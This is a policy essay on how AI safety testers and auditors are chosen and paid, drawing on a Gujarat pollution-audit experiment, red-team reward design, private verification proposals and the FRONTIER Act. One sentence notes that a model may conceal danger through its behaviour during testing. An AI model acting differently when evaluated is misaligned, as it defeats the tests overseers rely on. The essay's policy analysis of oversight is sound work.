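Developers can gain from choosing their tester even if every tester is honest. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and five testers mistakenly pass 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the dangerous models they test. All five pass 90% of safe models. If the regulator assigns testers at random, 60 dangerous models pass on average. If every developer hires the most lenient tester, 100 pass, and the chance that an approved model is dangerous rises from 7.7% to 12.2%.

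### An experiment with pollution auditors

Economists have tested a remedy in another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must have their pollution audited every year, and each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for 233 of 473 plants, which they picked at random. The experiment lasted two years and made four changes:

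1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. An independent technical agency revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. The researchers called these visits *back-checks*.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old rules, a suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in the smoke), but the true figure was 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest people.

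The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The largest reductions were at the plants with the highest emissions. The regulator punished extreme violations most severely, so an honest report exposed those plants to the heaviest penalties.

The experiment introduced the first three changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Randomly assigning auditors might achieve little on its own if the plants still paid them.

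### What carries over to AI

An AI regulator could copy all four changes by keeping a list of qualified testers, assigning them at random, paying them from fees that developers put into a common pool, and having a second team repeat part of each test. The tester in the first example could then fail a model without losing a contract.

The back-checks would be harder to copy for AI because regulators may have no numerical limit to test against. In Gujarat, a second inspector could measure the same chimney and compare the reading with such a limit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require developers to reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Two honest testers could see the same evidence and disagree about whether a model meets that standard, so a regulator that found a discrepancy wouldn't know whether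 the first tester had been biased.

Back-checks can still cover anything with a right answer, such as which version the tester examined, how many attempts it made and how it graded the replies. The regulator could also send testers some models with planted flaws, like those in AuditBench. If most testers missed the flaws in 6 of 20 models and one missed them in 12, the regulator would have reason to examine that tester's methods and effort.

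Far fewer companies would also be involved than in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act's strictest rules would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. If five companies qualified and each received a report every six months, there would be only ten reports a year. The regulator could have part of every report rechecked, but ten reports would be too few for an experiment like the one in Gujarat. Randomly assigning testers would also achieve less if only two or three were qualified.

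Finally, any honest auditor could measure the pollution in Gujarat. But better incentives for AI testers can't reveal a danger that nobody knows how to test for, or one that the model's behavior during testing conceals.

### Paying red teamers for what they find

Honest reporting is only part of the problem, because a tester also has to search hard. Rehse, Valet and Walter, in *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, a 2024 policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW, propose paying red teamers by results. They separate four roles that AI companies often combine:

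- The developer supplies the model and pays for the exercise.
- An independent organiser recruits the other participants and gives them access to the model.
- Red teamers look for inputs that produce unwanted behaviour.
- Validators decide whether the behaviour is really unwanted in the setting under test, and how serious it is.

Red teamers earn larger rewards for more harmful and more novel findings. Separate validators must grade the findings because red teamers could inflate their rewards by grading their own work. The validators also judge context, since an invented quotation is harmless in a novel but not in a news report.

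This design may reward finding many small faults, depending on the payment formula, which the brief does not specify. Suppose a red teamer can find a small fault in a day and earn $1,000 for it, while finding a way to extract weapons instructions takes 200 days on average. If the serious finding pays $50,000, the red teamer earns $250 a day by looking for it, less than by looking for small faults. It would have to pay $200,000 to match the daily earnings from small faults.

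Rewarding novelty discourages red teamers from submitting the same fault repeatedly. If each further example of a fault pays half as much as the last, the third earns only $250, no more than a day spent searching for serious faults. But a red teamer who can find a new kind of small fault every day can keep earning the full rate. The organiser could refuse to pay for faults below a minimum level of harm, or pay specialists a daily wage to work on the most serious risks whether or not they find anything.

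Unsuccessful searches matter because the stated goal of the design is to measure how hard it is to make a model misbehave. Rehse and colleagues suggest measuring this by the money or skill needed. If red teamers spent 980 of 1,000 paid days on small faults and 20 on biological weapons, finding no weapons faults would reflect only 20 days of work. The organiser therefore has to record the effort spent on each kind of harm, including unsuccessful searches.

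The brief argues that the developer should pay, as companies do for financial audits. A developer that has to reward every finding would save money by testing its model thoroughly first. But it would also save money by hiring an organiser that recruits weak red teamers. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the organiser and billing the developer, which would still have an incentive to test thoroughly.

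### Auditors and their levels of assurance

AI companies already hire outside testers, but some of the resulting reports can establish much more than others. In their 2026 auditing proposal, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to show how much an audit establishes. Auditors at lower levels rely heavily on information from the company and mainly examine a particular system, while those at higher levels take less on trust and examine the whole organisation.

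Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. Level 2, its near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires auditors to see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, which is a separate problem from a model deceiving its own developer.

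To protect auditors' independence, the paper calls for disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard contract terms that stop companies from seeking out a favourable auditor. It also calls for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. It doesn't choose a method, but the one used in the Gujarat trial is an obvious candidate.

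The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American accounting firms. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models and might gain business from the proposal, but strict supervision would also constrain them.

### The case for private verifiers

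Other proposals give private testers a formal role in regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

Ball argues that government regulators are unlikely to adapt quickly enough, while competing private bodies could try different methods. He proposes certifying companies instead of individual models, partly because developers update their models almost weekly. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, likewise praises the FRONTIER Act for leaving technical standards out of the law and for licensing organisations to assess each developer's approach.

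These licensed bodies are known as *independent verification organisations*. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, the non-profit that promotes the idea, describes a system in which government sets the desired safety outcomes, verifiers compete to check them, and the builder, tester and standard-setter are separate. This description leaves open who chooses the tester.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published in August 2026, objects mainly that under the leading proposals, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Competition makes verifiers better at providing what their customers want, and a developer may want an easy pass more than an accurate test. In Gujarat, which had a competitive market of private auditors, most of the plants that broke the particulate limit went undetected.

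But the Gujarat reform kept the private auditors and improved their reports by changing who chose and paid them. So the evidence supports AI Frontiers' criticism but doesn't show that private verification must fail. A government could license verifiers, as Fathom wants, and assign them itself.

### Insurers and government testers

AI Frontiers prefers mandatory liability insurance, because insurers would risk their own capital if they underestimated a model's danger.

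That incentive applies only to damage up to the policy's limit. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and the insurer's liability stops at $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million, so it has little reason to spend more than that on finding or preventing the danger.

Insurers may also refuse to cover AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers are adding exclusions for AI and that data is missing on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. It recommends an incident database, a federal backstop for catastrophic losses and the licensing of independent verifiers. On that view, insurance depends on verifiers and can't replace them.

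The remaining option is for the government to do the testing. On 1 October, Representative Pramila Jayapal released a framework for the National AI Charter Act, which is not yet a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), developers of high-risk systems would have to show in isolated government facilities that their systems are safe, and obtain federal approval before release. Fees from AI companies would fund a new authority, and executives would sign quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury.

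A government tester doesn't depend on repeat business from developers, but it needs scarce specialists, expensive computing power and protection from political pressure. Brundage and colleagues warn against relying entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise and capacity.

Comparisons with other industries don't settle who should run the tests, because in aviation, pharmaceuticals and accounting an outside body makes or supervises the final decision without doing all the testing. An August opinion piece in Fortune (2026) points out that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether its aircraft are ready to fly, that drug companies don't approve their own drugs, and that public companies don't certify their own accounts. But drug companies usually run and pay for their own trials, aviation regulators delegate some certification work to manufacturers' employees, and public companies pay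 their auditors.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act would create two layers of outside checks. The first would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, if the developer had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Each would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it followed the framework. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of certain incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

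Neither the developer nor this auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay couldn't depend on its conclusions. The developer therefore couldn't offer a bonus for a passing result, but the auditor could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again the next year.

The largest developers would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate, which is a harder question than whether the company had followed its own rules. Its work would cover models used only inside the company. The process has several steps:

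1. To obtain a licence, the verifier shows that it is independent of the AI industry and submits a plan of its methods.
2. At least every six months, it sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time. The report describes any limits on its access.
3. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier how it will correct any problems.
4. Within another week, the verifier gives its opinion on whether those corrections are adequate.
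5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time prevents the developer from privately negotiating the findings before the government sees them. If new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the verifier has seven days to report the change.

The government could order another assessment at any time to reproduce or validate the first, which would allow something like Gujarat's back-checks. But the bill doesn't require the government to order such checks, select them at random or use a different verifier.

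*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom opinion piece in the Washington Examiner about an earlier draft of the bill, describes independent verification as an independent crash test of the product. But the bill as introduced defines an assessment as a review of the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. A verifier could include its own model tests in its plan, but the bill doesn't expressly require it to run any.

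Licensed verifiers would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. The immunity might persuade more organisations to become verifiers, but it would also give them one less reason to avoid passing a model carelessly.

The main threat to a lenient verifier would be losing its licence. The government would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had verified lacked adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to list every conceivable problem to protect themselves, leaving the government to work out which ones matter.

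Developers that broke the main rules could face civil penalties of up to $1 million per day for each violation. If a violation were worth $100 million to the developer, the maximum penalty would match the gain only after 100 days, even if detection were certain. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Breaches of emergency orders could bring penalties of up to $10 million per day for each violation, according to a July summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors.

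### How the rules compare

The table covers laws, one bill and two sets of voluntary promises. The entries for SB 813, SB 315 and the voluntary agreements, particularly those marked "not confirmed", need checking against the final texts before anyone relies on them.

| Rule | Who tests? | Who sets the scope? | What is checked again? | What is disclosed? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The developer, often with outside evaluators under the code | The developer, within the Act and the code | The EU's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts | Detailed reports to the AI Office, and some public summaries | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
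| California SB 53 | The developer | The developer, in its framework | No outside audit required | Framework and model reports to the public; incidents and internal risks to the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | Independent assessors, if the developer opts in | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None for staying out |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, with an independent auditor | The developer sets its framework; the audit's scope is not confirmed | Independent audit | The developer's safety framework and how it handles catastrophic risks | Not confirmed |
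| New York RAISE Act | The developer | The developer, in its framework | No outside audit required | Framework to the public and incidents to the state | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The developer, an outside auditor and, for the largest companies, a licensed verifier | The developer sets its framework; the verifier's plan needs government approval | The government can order another assessment | Redacted reports to the public; the government can see verifiers' full reports | Up to $1 million per violation per day for most breaches |
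| White House accord | The company, with an external auditor | Not confirmed | External audit of internal controls | Not confirmed | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators with access inside the company | Agreement between the company and the evaluators | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None in law |

The EU's rules give a public authority the clearest power to test a model itself. Under the code of practice, outside evaluators also test many models, but developers can sometimes avoid this if a model is similar to one already judged safe or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. The code is less strict about company-wide audits. It requires developers to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board, but lets them decide whether an outsider does the checking (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025, *How frontier AI companies could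 implement an internal audit function*).

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mostly require developers to report what they have done. A developer must disclose how it assesses catastrophic risks, but it largely chooses the tests, and having to disclose results can discourage it from looking for more. These laws are most useful if a developer's report later proves false or shows that the developer ignored its own framework. Illinois's SB 315 differs from these laws mainly in requiring independent audits, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

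Accounts conflict on whether SB 813 became law. AI Frontiers wrote in August that the bill had failed that session, but GovBuddy's record shows that the governor approved it in September. The version AI Frontiers described protected certified developers from liability, and developers would need to check the final text before relying on that protection.

Connecticut is also trying private verification. According to AI Frontiers, the state's 2026 AI law allows its consumer-protection department to approve up to five verifiers in a pilot lasting several years. Certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully shield it from liability. Virginia has asked a state commission to study private verification.

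Companies' voluntary promises may give testers better access than some of the laws do. In September, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside groups access to internal material. The White House accord, which six companies signed, also in September, calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these commitments is legally enforceable, so a company could withdraw access when it has the most to hide.

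### Changes since October

The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Trahan, its Democratic co-author, has since begun to rewrite it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

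The revision would also change which state laws can stay in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the introduced bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers regarding risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. According to Trahan's summary of 19 November, the revision would instead let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. She hadn't released the full text by 29 November.

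The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes first, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. Competing proposals include a Senate bill from three Democrats, which PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reported in October.

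Even if the bill passed quickly, checks wouldn't start immediately. The introduced version gives the government 180 days to write the rules for verifiers. The largest developers then have up to a year to hire a verifier, counted from when the government licenses the first available one. If the bill became law in early 2027 and the government took all 180 days, those developers might not need a verifier until the second half of 2028.
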